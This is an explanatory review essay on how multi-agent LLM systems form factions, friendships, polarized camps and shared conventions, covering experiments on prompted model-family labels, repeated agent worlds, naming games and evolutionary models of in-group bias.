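Developers often build teams of agents from several companies' models, and an agent's prompt may state which model each teammate runs on. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond to this information. The teams had 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five families of open-weight models, including Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

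The teams played two games. In Leader Election, every agent voted each round for a representative, and the team succeeded once one candidate had at least three quarters of the votes. In Exclusion, every agent voted each round to remove another agent, and removal required about two thirds of the votes. The team succeeded if it shrank to a set size in time, for example from nine agents to three. After voting, each agent sent its vote and a short message to two others of its choice, and saw only the messages addressed to it. The team won or lost as a whole, so no agent gained anything by backing its own family.

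The researchers varied only the labels in the prompt. The unlabeled version listed teammates by number, such as "agent_0". The version with true labels listed them in the form "agent_0 (Qwen)" and also included the model family of the agent receiving the prompt. A third version shuffled the labels so that every agent had a false one, and a fourth replaced the family names with colors such as teal and coral.

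To find out who sided with whom, Del Giudice and colleagues gave each ordered pair of agents a weight:

*weight from A to B = rounds in which A messaged B and B's next vote matched A's ÷ rounds in which A messaged B*

Suppose A1 is a Qwen agent with two Qwen teammates, A4 and A5, and two Gemma teammates, A7 and A9. Over four rounds it sends eight messages:

| Recipient | Messages from A1 | Matching next votes | Weight |
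|---|---|---|---|
| A4 (Qwen) | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| A5 (Qwen) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A7 (Gemma) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A9 (Gemma) | 0 | 0 | counts as 0 |

The average weight is 0.625 toward Qwen agents and 0.25 toward Gemma agents, so the homophily ratio is 0.625 ÷ 0.25 = 2.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference. The researchers calculated the ratio over all pairs in a game. It reflects both whom agents contact and how often they agree afterward. In the example, A5 and A7 agreed with A1 equally often, and A9 lowers the Gemma average only because A1 never wrote to it. The weight also doesn't prove that a message changed a vote, since A4 might have voted the same way without it.

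A second measure checks for factions. An algorithm that doesn't see the labels looks for communities, sets of agents whose votes often match each other's but rarely match outsiders'. A score called adjusted mutual information then measures how closely these communities match the labels. It is about 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they coincide. Del Giudice and colleagues counted an experiment as factional only if both the ratio and this score were clearly above chance over 50 games.

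The researchers ran 12 experiments with true family labels, 12 with shuffled labels, and 12 with no labels, each set covering both games, three team sizes, and equal or unequal families. Factions appeared in all 24 experiments with labels and in none of the 12 without them.

| What the prompts showed | What the score compares communities with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
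| True families | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled families | Labels shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled families | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

With true labels, the homophily ratio was between 1.65 and 2.46 in Leader Election and between 2.98 and 4.72 in Exclusion.

The agents sided with those announced as members of their own model family, even when the announcement was false. They had little chance of noticing the error, because without a label they named their family correctly in only 35% of answers when asked. Given a false label, they repeated it 78% of the time. One Qwen model whose prompt called it a GPT agent wrote to two others, "As a fellow Gpt agent, supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence."

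The reputation of the family names can't explain the factions, because factions also formed when the labels were colors. With nine agents in equal families, the score was lower for colors than for true family names in Leader Election (0.43 against 0.53) and higher in Exclusion (0.82 against 0.76). Similar writing styles can't explain the factions either. Messages from a model's true family were slightly more predictable to it with or without labels, but the factions formed around the labels rather than the true families.

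The size of the effect depends on the models. In Leader Election with nine agents in families of equal size, the score fell from 0.53 to 0.27 without Gemma, though it stayed well above chance. The study included no closed models, so nobody knows how strongly those would respond to the labels.

The factions are good evidence that labels change whom agents side with, but weaker evidence that agents feel they belong to a family. An agent in these games has to find allies and knows almost nothing about its teammates except a number and a label, so it may use the label for lack of other information. The prompts may also encourage political behavior. In Leader Election, the winner becomes the team's only channel to humans and passes on their orders, which gives a model some reason to write as if representation mattered. The same prompts produced no factions without labels, so they aren't enough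 on their own, but they may still affect what agents do with a label. A game with less political wording would show how much.

### What factions cost

Teams with true labels took longer, generated more text and failed more often. Each cell in the table gives the number for teams without labels first, then the number for teams with true labels. Tokens are the word fragments that a model generates, and operators usually pay by the token.

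| Task and team size | Success | Rounds | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election, 9 | 100% → 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 | 91 → 161 |
| Leader Election, 12 | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114 → 208 |
| Leader Election, 25 | 99% → 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 | 216 → 403 |
| Exclusion, 9 | 100% → 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 | 166 → 227 |
| Exclusion, 12 | 83% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219 → 295 |
| Exclusion, 25 | 8% → 0% | 29.9 → 30.0 | 623 → 711 |
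| Science questions, 9 | 82% → 75% | 8.4 → 11.0 | 316 → 346 |
| Science questions, 12 | 72% → 64% | 12.6 → 14.5 | 395 → 430 |

Del Giudice and colleagues report that, on average across the two games, teams with labels needed 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens, and succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 96% without labels. The success rates leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which teams almost never won even without labels.

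The voting rules explain why factions are so damaging. A nine-agent team needs seven votes to elect a leader, and a family of three has only three. If each family backs its own candidate, nobody wins until some agents vote for a candidate from another family. If the agents used labels only as a convenient way to reach agreement, they chose a poor method, because voting by label splits the team among several candidates when it needs to agree on one.

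The science questions come from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level problems. The team elected a leader as before, and the leader's answer counted as the team's. In one game, a Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had a wrong one, because "Qwen models are usually reliable". A round later, two Qwen agents sent it the wrong answer, and it adopted that answer. The candidate it had voted for then won the election, and the team got the question wrong. A team also failed if it elected nobody before time ran out.

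### Hiding the labels

The obvious remedy is to remove model names from the prompts, which takes almost no effort. The experiments without labels show that this works for these teams, and the result agrees with Lee's finding that trust bias nearly vanished when prompts hid the target's group. Del Giudice and colleagues also cite work by Choi, Zhu and Li in which debating agents were less biased toward their own earlier answers when the prompt didn't show which answers were theirs.

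Hiding model names may deprive agents of useful information, however. If one family is much better at chemistry, its teammates have a good reason to listen to it on a chemistry question. Knowing the family also helps an agent judge how much weight to give agreement, because four copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots. Del Giudice and colleagues propose that the program coordinating the team keep the model names, so that it can assign work and trace errors, while the agents see only descriptions of relevant abilities. The proposal is sensible but untested. If a shared color can divide a team, a shared description such as "good at chemistry" might do so too. Describing each agent's record separately would avoid creating a common tag.

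Removing labels wouldn't prevent divisions that start from disagreement. Caticha and colleagues simulated populations of 100 simple learning agents that exchanged yes-or-no opinions on a list of issues. Each agent came to trust those that agreed with it, learned from those it trusted, and moved away from the opinions of those it distrusted. Two opposed camps formed even when every agent ignored labels, and the camps were unrelated to the labels. When enough agents favored those with the same label, the camps matched the labels. When that bias was very strong, agents' trust matched the labels even where their opinions didn't.

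These populations contained no language models, but Caticha and colleagues tested one language model on single updates. Its opinions moved in the direction their equations predict in 94.7% of 550 measurements, and its trust did so in 86% of 712 measurements. A population of language models might therefore divide in the same way, though other model behaviors could prevent it.

### Fifty agents with nothing to do

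In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let 50 agents choose whom to interact with. Each agent had its own persona, a memory it wrote for itself, and access to a public feed, private messages and group chats. The agents had no task, assigned groups or list of suggested contacts.

The researchers ran this world ten times from the same starting point on a Qwen model, so only chance in the model's output and the timing of its turns could make the histories differ. Many simulations of agent societies run only once, and a single run can't show which friendships or clusters arose by chance. Chen cites an audit in which most reported collective effects in such societies vanished or reversed once researchers added proper controls.

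Alisch and colleagues counted two agents as in contact during an hour if either one messaged or mentioned the other, or read something the other had written. A pair in contact for seven hours in a row counted as lasting. At first almost every agent was in contact with others, but most contacts soon ended. Each hour, about 57% of the pairs in contact but not yet lasting lost contact, and 4% became lasting. A pair out of contact had a 1.4% chance of resuming in any hour, while a lasting pair had an 81% chance of continuing. After 56 hours, an average of 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs had become lasting. A typical agent had about three lasting partners and had more than half of its lasting contact with one of them.

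Homophily had little to do with these choices. Agents didn't favor others from the same region, and connected agents had only slightly similar personalities. The way agents wrote at first contact predicted lasting pairs better. Pairs whose early messages expressed similar and unusually strong emotions became lasting pairs at 1.24 times the usual rate. But emotions and other expressed traits added almost nothing to predictions that already included how much the two agents had communicated in the same two hours.

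Much of this could happen simply because agents tend to reply to messages. Each reply triggers a notification that prompts the other agent to check its messages and answer, so two agents can keep talking even if neither is attached to the other.

Twenty-three pairs of agents nevertheless lasted in at least four of the ten worlds. A few sociable agents could produce such repeats by pairing with many others, so the researchers reshuffled the partners while keeping each agent's number of partners the same. This gave an expected count of 12.2, so something about particular combinations of agents seems to matter. The tendency was limited to a small number of pairs, since 174 pairs lasted in at least two worlds, slightly fewer than the 189 expected.

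The result also depends on the model. In ten worlds run on Llama 4 Scout, no pair recurred in four or more worlds, though chance alone would have produced about two such pairs. In one world run on Gemini 3.8 Flash and one on GLM-4.5-Air, agents hardly paired off. Of 49 possible partners, each agent kept lasting contact with an average of 39 in the Gemini world and 23 in the GLM world.

In another experiment, Alisch and colleagues swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents but left their personas in place. One of the two, Leonard, had a lasting partner named Mary. In a run without the swap, Mary sent Leonard's account 574 messages. After the swap, Mary sent that account none and began writing to the account that now held Leonard's memory. This was a single swap lasting one day, but it fits the view that a bond between agents consists largely of what they have stored about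 each other and how they behave as a result.

### Why other studies find more homophily

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, found far stronger homophily than Alisch and colleagues did. They told a model that it was a new member of a social network and gave it one attribute, such as "liberal". They then showed it a list of up to 50 members, with each member's attribute and number of connections, and asked it to choose three. They repeated this until the network had 350 members, and made more than a million such requests to four models.

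The study measured homophily with an assortativity coefficient, which is 0 if links ignore the attribute and 1 if every link joins members who share it. For two groups with equal numbers of links, the coefficient is twice the share of links within groups, minus one, so it is 0.8 if 90% of links stay within a group. GPT-4o mini came close to 1 on almost every attribute. The other three models varied more, but every model's average was positive. Political orientation divided the networks most, and gender and education least.

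This procedure shows how a model chooses from a list, not how agents form ties. The agents never exchanged messages, those chosen had no say, and the model remembered nothing from one choice to the next. The prompt gave only two facts about each candidate, so the model had little else to base its choice on. The models used whatever information the list contained. When the researchers removed the attributes and left only the numbers of connections, the models mostly picked the members with the most.

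Alisch and colleagues explain the contrast by how agents learn about one another. Agents choose by attribute when candidates come with attributes attached, but conversation matters more when agents discover one another through it. The explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different models and examined different traits. Alisch and colleagues report on region and personality, while the largest effect in the other study was for politics. Language models may exaggerate the role of politics in particular, as Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues found in *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks but Overestimate Political Homophily* when they had models generate whole networks. Running the same agents with and without an annotated list of partners would show how much the list matters.

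*Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation closer to free interaction, in which thousands of agents discussed party allegiance, gun control or abortion. Each agent could message an existing connection or a random new agent to persuade it, and agents updated their opinions after reading these messages. The share of neutral agents fell from about 40% to 22.5% on party allegiance, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control, with the rest in a left-leaning or right-leaning camp. Contact within the same camp rose to between 48.5% and 88.3% of all interactions.

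Part of that rise can be explained without homophily. If each camp includes 30% of the agents, random contact stays within a camp 18% of the time (0.3² + 0.3²). Once nobody is neutral and the camps are equal, that share rises to 50%. The upper figure of 88.3% is much harder to explain this way. Agents also met opponents in only 7.4–10.2% of interactions, less than the 18% that random contact would have produced even at the start. Unless one camp included nearly all the agents, agents clustered with those who agreed with them.

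But the researchers supplied much of what the agents clustered around. They assigned every agent its first opinion and connections, chose well-known divisive issues, and had agents argue for their side. In some runs, they also had agents check their messages and opinions for consistency and rewrite them if necessary, which helps agents hold on to a position. No instruction mentioned avoiding opponents, so the study does show that agents with political opinions can segregate, but not whether they would have divided over anything if they hadn't been given sides. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) had earlier found that agents could drift toward extreme positions, but its design also supplied the echo chambers.

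Homophily also appears outside purpose-built experiments. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) examined a year of activity on Chirper.ai, a social media platform for agents, with 7 million posts and interactions among 32,000 agents. It found homophily and social influence like those in human networks. This counts against the idea that homophily comes only from lists of candidates, but it doesn't show that agents prefer their own kind. If a platform's recommendation system shows agents posts similar to their own, an agent that replies at random will appear to seek out similar partners. Agents that talk to each other may also become alike after they meet, through social influence.

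### Pairs, clusters and groups

For the purposes of group identity, agents form a group only if they treat one another differently from outsiders and that distinction survives when individuals join or leave. Frequent contact alone is not enough. Del Giudice and colleagues' factions have a clear boundary, but the researchers created it by writing the labels.

Alisch and colleagues assigned no group boundary in their worlds, but the agents' networks still contained clusters. The average modularity, a measure of how cleanly a network divides into densely connected parts, was 0.43, which is typical of human social networks. However, an algorithm found these clusters using the whole network, which no agent could see. The researchers tested whether particular pairs formed again, but not whether agents recognized a cluster as their own or favored its other members.

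Unlabeled agents can also form spatial clusters. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid around a virtual bar that became uncomfortably crowded once it held 12 agents. The prompt set no task, and agents could talk only to those nearby. In ten runs, they consistently gathered into clusters before the bar became crowded. Replacing the bar with a library didn't produce the same pattern, so the clustering probably came from what GPT-4o had learned about bars rather than from a general tendency to form groups. In one run, hashtags such as "#collaboration" appeared in one cluster and soon spread to the others, so they didn't distinguish the clusters.

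The two communities that formed around abortion in Piao and colleagues' simulation come closest to being self-formed groups with a boundary. Agents contacted their own camp more, and in further tests they described its members more favorably than they described their opponents. The agents sorted themselves into these communities, but they did so along a political division that the program had given them and that appears in any language model's training data. None of these populations has invented a group of its own and then treated outsiders differently because of it, with the possible exception of the agents that organized themselves on a message board in July 2026.

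This would be easy to test with Alisch and colleagues' saved copies of their agents. An experimenter could introduce an agent to two strangers, one described as a friend of several agents in its cluster and the other as a friend of agents in a different cluster, and ask it to divide ten points between the two strangers. If the agent favored the first stranger, even when it had never dealt with that stranger's friends, then the cluster would matter to the agent and not just be a grouping found by an algorithm.

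## Whether group bias is copied from human text

Language models learn from text that people wrote, including accounts of Tajfel's experiments and many stories about rival teams, parties and nations. A model that favors the Blue team may just be copying that text. This is hard to rule out because an agent would give its teammate more points whether it became attached to its group during the experiment or recognized a minimal-group experiment and reproduced the published result. The repeated worlds of Alisch and colleagues could show which friendships arose by chance, but rerunning an experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, because every copy of a model has learned from the same text.

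### Models that recognize the experiment

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this objection to a study of conventions, in which paired agents earned points for choosing the same option and whole populations settled on one. "Data leakage" means that a model's training data already contained what the experiment was supposed to discover. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what a player should do after a successful match, and how the population would end up. Most models recognized a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that the whole population would converge.

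Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the original study, accept in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that contamination is a concern but deny that it rules out genuinely emergent behavior. They had already pointed out that their game rewards every option equally, so an agent that has learned that populations converge still has no basis for choosing a particular option. That defense doesn't work for group bias, because a model that has learned the minimal-group literature can use it to pick which recipient to favor.

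A model that can name a game when asked may still not use that knowledge while playing. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that recognition affects behavior. It audited 42 studies of simulated societies against six requirements.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or values |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to statistics that the researcher supplies |
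| Memory | Agents keep and update a record of what has happened |
| Minimal control | Instructions don't push agents toward the expected result |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is testing |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on real people, not just with a theory |

Only three of the 34 studies that Zhou and colleagues could assess met all six criteria. Five models read the instructions from these studies and correctly inferred the purpose in 47.6% of cases. The models also judged that 65.3% of the instructions steered agents too much, but that figure is probably too high because they often counted ordinary personality descriptions as steering.

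Zhou and colleagues then reran five of the experiments with better controls. One tested Fritz Heider's balance theory, which says that people avoid certain patterns of friendship, such as having two friends who are enemies. When the prompt listed who liked whom, 60.7% of trios ended up balanced, and agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. The share fell to 34.4% when agents had to work out the relationships from conversation. Hiding the purpose of the experiment accounted for more of this drop than giving the agents different personalities.

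Even the higher figure is weak evidence that agents seek balance, because five of the eight possible patterns, or 62.5%, would count as balanced if a coin toss decided each of the three relationships. But the references to Heider show that agents sometimes recognize an experiment and reason from its theory. Bose's line-judgment result also suggests this, since the model conformed to the majority only when the prompt named Asch's study.

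Better controls sometimes make agents more like people. In another rerun, agents chose friends after talking to them rather than after seeing a list of how many friends everyone had, and the resulting network looked more like real Twitter data.

Some of the principles matter mainly when researchers use agents as substitutes for people. Soffer and colleagues used scripted peers, which fail the interaction test, and Chen's agents have no personalities, but both experiments still show how models respond to a label. The unawareness principle matters more to the question of whether models copy group bias from human text.

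### Results that recitation doesn't predict

Chen responds to the objection that the agents are repeating findings from their training data by pointing to the reversed histories, after which all fifteen OpenAI models favored the out-group. An agent repeating the textbook result would have favored its own group whatever the history contained.

This is a good reply to the claim that agents recite one famous finding. It is weaker against the broader claim that they learned their social habits from human text, because that text also shows people going along with their group. Psychologists had even published the finding that members of minimal groups follow their group's norms. A model can also predict results it has never read. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* cites research in which GPT-4's simulated responses closely tracked the effects found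 in hundreds of comparisons with people, including some from after its training data ended. The paper argues that a correct prediction doesn't show how the model produced it.

Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model has seen. This rules out memorized answers, but a model could still apply what it learned about people from other games.

Another approach is to change one part of a simulation at a time. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, did this for social norms. Twelve agents in groups of four played 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every agent got ten points and could put any number of them into a shared fund, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. Each point contributed returned only 0.4 points to the agent that gave it, so an agent earned more by keeping its points, even though contributing them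 increased the group's total.

High contributions could come from imitation, strategy or a norm. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that a norm requires agents to have expectations about what others do and about what they ought to do. They asked each agent privately about both and ran versions of the game with and without these questions, a group discussion, and a system that grouped agents by reputation.

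The questions alone raised average contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 points on all four models. Once agents were answering them, adding discussion or reputation did not consistently raise contributions further, but discussion brought the agents' expectations closer together. By the last three rounds, agents' estimates of a typical contribution had a standard deviation of about 0.10 points with discussion and 0.32 without it.

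However, the program put each agent's answers into that agent's later prompts, so asking the questions could have affected its later responses. The instructions also let agents adjust to "what seems to be expected in the group", which encourages them to follow a norm.

Muralidharan and colleagues used no group labels and list social identity among the factors they left out, but their method would suit Chen's game. An experimenter could ask A3 how much Blue agents usually give their teammates and how much they should give. If the two answers differed and A3's choices followed its answer about how much they should give, A3 would be doing more than repeating what it had seen.

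*The Contagion Tensor* (2026) turns this approach into a general procedure. The researcher finds the part of the program that could produce an effect by design, switches it off while keeping everything else fixed, and calls the effect an artifact if it disappears. In a fake news simulation by Zhou and colleagues, for example, 56% of agents came to believe the news when the prompt told them to show confirmation bias, compared with 33% when that line was removed.

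An experimenter can delete an instruction, a label or a log, but not what the model learned in training. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) contrasts language models, which start with extensive knowledge of social behavior, with older kinds of learning agents, which start with none. Researchers can use those older agents to test whether group bias arises without human text.

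### Agents that learned from no human text

In an evolutionary model by Hammond and Axelrod (2006), in *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism*, the agents can't learn, remember or reason. They live on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, and each has a visible tag, such as a color. Each also has one inherited rule for neighbors with the same tag and another for neighbors with a different tag. Both rules are either to cooperate or not, which makes four strategies possible:

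| Neighbor has the same tag | Neighbor has a different tag | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Help everyone |
| Cooperate | Refuse | Favor the in-group |
| Refuse | Cooperate | Favor the out-group |
| Refuse | Refuse | Help nobody |

The simulation begins with an empty grid and runs for 2,000 cycles. In each cycle, new agents arrive, neighbors play a one-move prisoner's dilemma, agents reproduce, and finally some die. Cooperating lowers an agent's chance of reproducing and raises its neighbor's chance by more. Offspring inherit their parent's tag and rules and settle in an empty cell next to the parent.

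In Brookings' *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism*, favoring the in-group became the common strategy under a wide range of conditions and supported a great deal of cooperation, even though each game had only one move. This happened without reciprocity, reputation, conformity or leadership, and no agent needed a concept of a group.

The likely reason is kinship, since offspring settle beside their parents and a neighbor with the same tag is usually a relative with the same rules. Agents that help such neighbors are mostly helping copies of themselves, and avoid wasting help on strangers who might not return it. Jansson (2013), in *Pitfalls in Spatial Modelling of Ethnocentrism*, objects that agents interact mostly with clones, so the model explains little about ethnocentrism. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* adds that cooperation rises further when the model has no groups, and that the original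 findings depend on the model's assumptions about geography.

These criticisms limit what the grid model can explain about language models. A tag on the grid carries useful information about kinship, while Chen's team names carried none. The grid model does show that favoritism based on a tag can arise without anyone describing it in words.

Groups can also form without tags. In *The Emergence of "Us and Them" in 80 Lines of Code*, Gray, Rand and colleagues simulated identical agents that returned the treatment they received (reciprocity) and tended to befriend their friends' friends (transitivity). The agents split into groups whose members cooperated with one another and defected against outsiders. Agents can therefore behave as if they share an identity when they don't, so the same behavior among language-model agents doesn't by itself show that they share one.

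The agents in Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025), *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, learned during their own lifetimes through deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. They received raw pixels as input and had no human text or built-in social bias, but they still developed a bias based on color, an arbitrary difference between groups.

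Köster and colleagues trace the bias to familiarity and reward. An agent that has often earned rewards with partners of one color learns to associate that color with reward, and it has had less practice with partners of another color. The bias didn't depend only on how often the agent had met each group. Enough good experiences with the unfamiliar group could remove it, although it took longer to unlearn than to learn.

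This supports the theory that group bias can develop through ordinary learning, without an evolved instinct. But a reinforcement learner needs experience with a color before the color biases its choices, whereas the language model GPT-5.6 Terra gave almost everything to its own team when given only a label, with no history in the prompt.

### Adding a bias to opinion and trust

The learning agents in Caticha and colleagues' simulations also contained no human text. These agents formed two camps even when they ignored labels, and the mathematics shows why. A receiver hears another agent's opinion on an issue and starts with two probabilities: *p*, that the opinion is right, and *q*, that the sender is unreliable. The receiver can explain the message in two ways. Either the opinion is right and the sender is reliable, or the opinion is wrong and the sender is unreliable:

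*probability of the message = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q*

Suppose a receiver thinks an opinion has a 10% chance of being right and the sender has a 20% chance of being unreliable. The probability of receiving this message is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, so the message is surprising. The receiver then adjusts both beliefs in the direction that would have made the message less surprising, moving toward the sender's opinion and trusting the sender less. Other things being equal, the belief it was less sure of changes more, which here is its trust in the sender.

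The direction of each change depends on whether *p* and *q* are above or below one half:

| Receiver's starting point | Change in opinion | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a trusted sender | Grows firmer | Rises |
| Disagrees with a trusted sender | Moves toward the sender's | Falls |
| Agrees with a distrusted sender | Weakens | Rises |
| Disagrees with a distrusted sender | Moves further from the sender's | Falls |

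Agreement and trust therefore reinforce each other, as do disagreement and distrust, so small differences at the start can grow into two opposed camps.

Caticha and colleagues then gave each agent an arbitrary label, A or B, and made some of the agents biased. A biased agent scores its agreement with a message on a scale where zero is neutral. It adds a fixed amount *b* to the score if the sender shares its label and subtracts *b* if not:

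*perceived agreement = actual agreement ± b*

For example, an agent with a bias of 0.5 might slightly disagree with a message and score it −0.3. If the sender has the same label as the agent, the score becomes 0.2 and the agent trusts the sender more, but if the same message comes from a sender with the other label, the score becomes −0.8 and the agent trusts the sender less.

In populations of 100 agents, the researchers varied the size of *b* and the share of agents that had it. Four collective states appeared.

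| Bias in the population | Does trust follow the labels? | Do opinions follow the labels? | Do agents trust those they agree with? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, and against the agent's own label | In reverse | No | No |
| Very weak or very rare | No | No | Yes |
| Common, and toward the agent's own label | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong toward the agent's own label, but many agents unbiased | Yes | No | Yes |

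No stable camps form in the first state, because if A agents distrust one another and trust B agents, a B agent that trusts two A agents will hear them contradict each other. In the last state, biased agents base their trust on the labels, while unbiased agents continue a disagreement unrelated to them. This state barely changed when the researchers extended some runs from 500 interactions per pair to a million, so it doesn't seem to be temporary.

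The result also depends on how agents learn. Caticha and colleagues report that agents do not come to discriminate when they use a simpler learning rule that strengthens associations without tracking uncertainty in the same way.

The researchers checked the update rule against GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model related to Terra. In the opinion test, the model played an analyst who had to settle a question such as which of two fictional canal locks had opened first. It read six conflicting records and sometimes a colleague's verdict, along with a statement of how accurate that colleague had been in the past. The researchers then added contrary records until the model changed its answer. They measured the verdict's influence by comparing how many records this took with and without the verdict. In the trust test, the model estimated the chance that another agent's judgment was sound, before and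 after reading a new message from that agent.

The changes closely followed the equations, with correlations of 0.90 for opinion and 0.85 for trust. This is reasonable evidence that one language model handles testimony roughly as the simulated agents do, though nobody has shown that a population of such models would reach the same four states.

Neither test included group labels, so they give no evidence that *b* exists in a language model or of its size. The researchers put the bias into the simulation by hand, so the simulation shows how interaction can spread and organize a preference for one's own label, but not where that preference comes from. Luna may also have learned from its human training text how to weigh testimony.

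### Finding the source in a particular experiment

The most direct evidence that human text can supply group bias comes from Hu and colleagues' study, in which training on partisan text made models several times more hostile to out-groups. The bare label effect must also come from the model's training and the wording of the prompt, since the agent sees no record of any interactions. However, human text doesn't determine the outcome. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were presumably trained on much the same kinds of stories about rival groups, yet they split the points evenly when they were given only a label.

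Reinforcement learners can develop group bias through interaction, without human text. That doesn't mean language-model agents acquire their bias in the same way, especially since the model usually stays fixed during an experiment and only the text in its prompt changes.

Most experiments on shared history involve both sources, because agents' initial preferences shape the log they later read. Even Chen's scripted logs can't show where the model learned to follow such a record, and human text is an obvious candidate.

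Barrie and Törnberg doubt that anyone can settle the question without strict control over the training data. A researcher with that control could train two models on the same text, but remove accounts of minimal-group experiments for one of them. If only the model trained on those accounts favored its own label, recitation would be the likely explanation. If both did, the researcher could also remove stories about rival groups in general. But so much human writing concerns such groups that the filtered model might be worse at understanding people.

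## How conventions and beliefs spread between agents

The study of conventions that Barrie and Törnberg criticized used a task called the naming game. It shows how agents can form a shared practice without being asked to agree as a group.

### One round of the naming game

In the naming game, two players try to pick the same name without consulting each other. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had populations of 24 agents play this game. Each population consisted of copies of one model, and the agents chose from ten names, each a single letter of the alphabet.

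On each turn, the program paired two agents at random and each chose a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last five encounters, with both players' letters and the points. It gave the player the goal of maximizing its own score but didn't mention a wider population or explain how the program chose partners. The model predicted what a player would choose next, and the program treated the prediction as the agent's move.

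Suppose there are only two letters, Q and M, and A3 meets A7 when neither has played before. A3 picks Q, A7 picks M, and both lose 50 points. The table shows what an agent running on Llama 3.1 does next.

| What the agent remembers | Chance that it picks M |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% |
| It played Q and its partner played M | 95% |
| It played M and its partner played Q | 0.5% |
| Both played Q | 0.3% |
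| Both played M | 99% |

A3 will almost certainly switch to M and A7 to Q, so they would probably still choose different letters if they were paired again immediately. But the program will probably give each a new partner. After a match, an agent nearly always repeats the letter it used. Each match therefore makes two agents more likely to use that letter with others, and one letter eventually becomes the convention.

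When agents chose from ten letters, populations on three of the four models agreed on one letter by the fifteenth population round. A population round is long enough for every agent to play at least once on average. Populations on the fourth model, the older Llama 2, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters.

### A preference that develops during play

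Some letters won far more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, the populations always settled on A, because single agents preferred it. When the choice was limited to ten letters that didn't include A, agents on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference in their first choice, but their populations still favored certain letters.

The two-letter game shows where such a preference can come from. A Llama 3.1 agent that has failed with M and then with Q returns to M 85% of the time, but one that has failed with Q and then with M returns to Q only 45% of the time. These memories are the same except that the letters are swapped, so a model that treated the letters alike would return to the first letter equally often in both cases. Averaged over the eight most likely memories, the chance of choosing M in the third encounter is 56%. This small advantage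 leads to more matches on M, and as agents remember those matches, the advantage grows.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a minority could overturn a convention. They started every agent with a memory of only one letter, then introduced committed agents that always chose the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% on Llama 3, or one agent in a population of 48, to 67% on Llama 2. A comparable experiment with people supports a threshold of about 25%. On every model, the letter populations tended to favor was harder to overturn. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favored letter without any committed agents. Since the committed agents only repeated a letter, the wide range probably reflects how strongly each model leans toward one letter more than how persuasive a minority can be.

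### Why larger populations are more predictable

The same three researchers and a fourth colleague then asked whether population size affects which name wins (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*). They used four models and eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his".

Running thousands of language-model agents would have cost too much, so the researchers simulated them. They gave one copy of each model every possible memory and recorded the probability that it would choose each word. An encounter has four possible results, because each player can choose either of two words, so an agent that remembers up to five encounters can have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories. The simulated agents drew words with the recorded probabilities. Runs with the actual models closely matched the simulations.

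In populations of 24 agents on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, interaction affected the starting preference in three ways.

| Words | Single agents at the start | Populations |
|---|---|---|
| American, Mexican | Leaned toward "Mexican" | Favored "Mexican" more strongly |
| White, African | Had no clear preference | Favored "African" |
| straight, gay | Leaned toward "straight" | Favored "gay" |

The result also depended on the model. Qwen and Phi-4 populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 populations settled on "his", although individual agents from all four models started with nearly the same preference.

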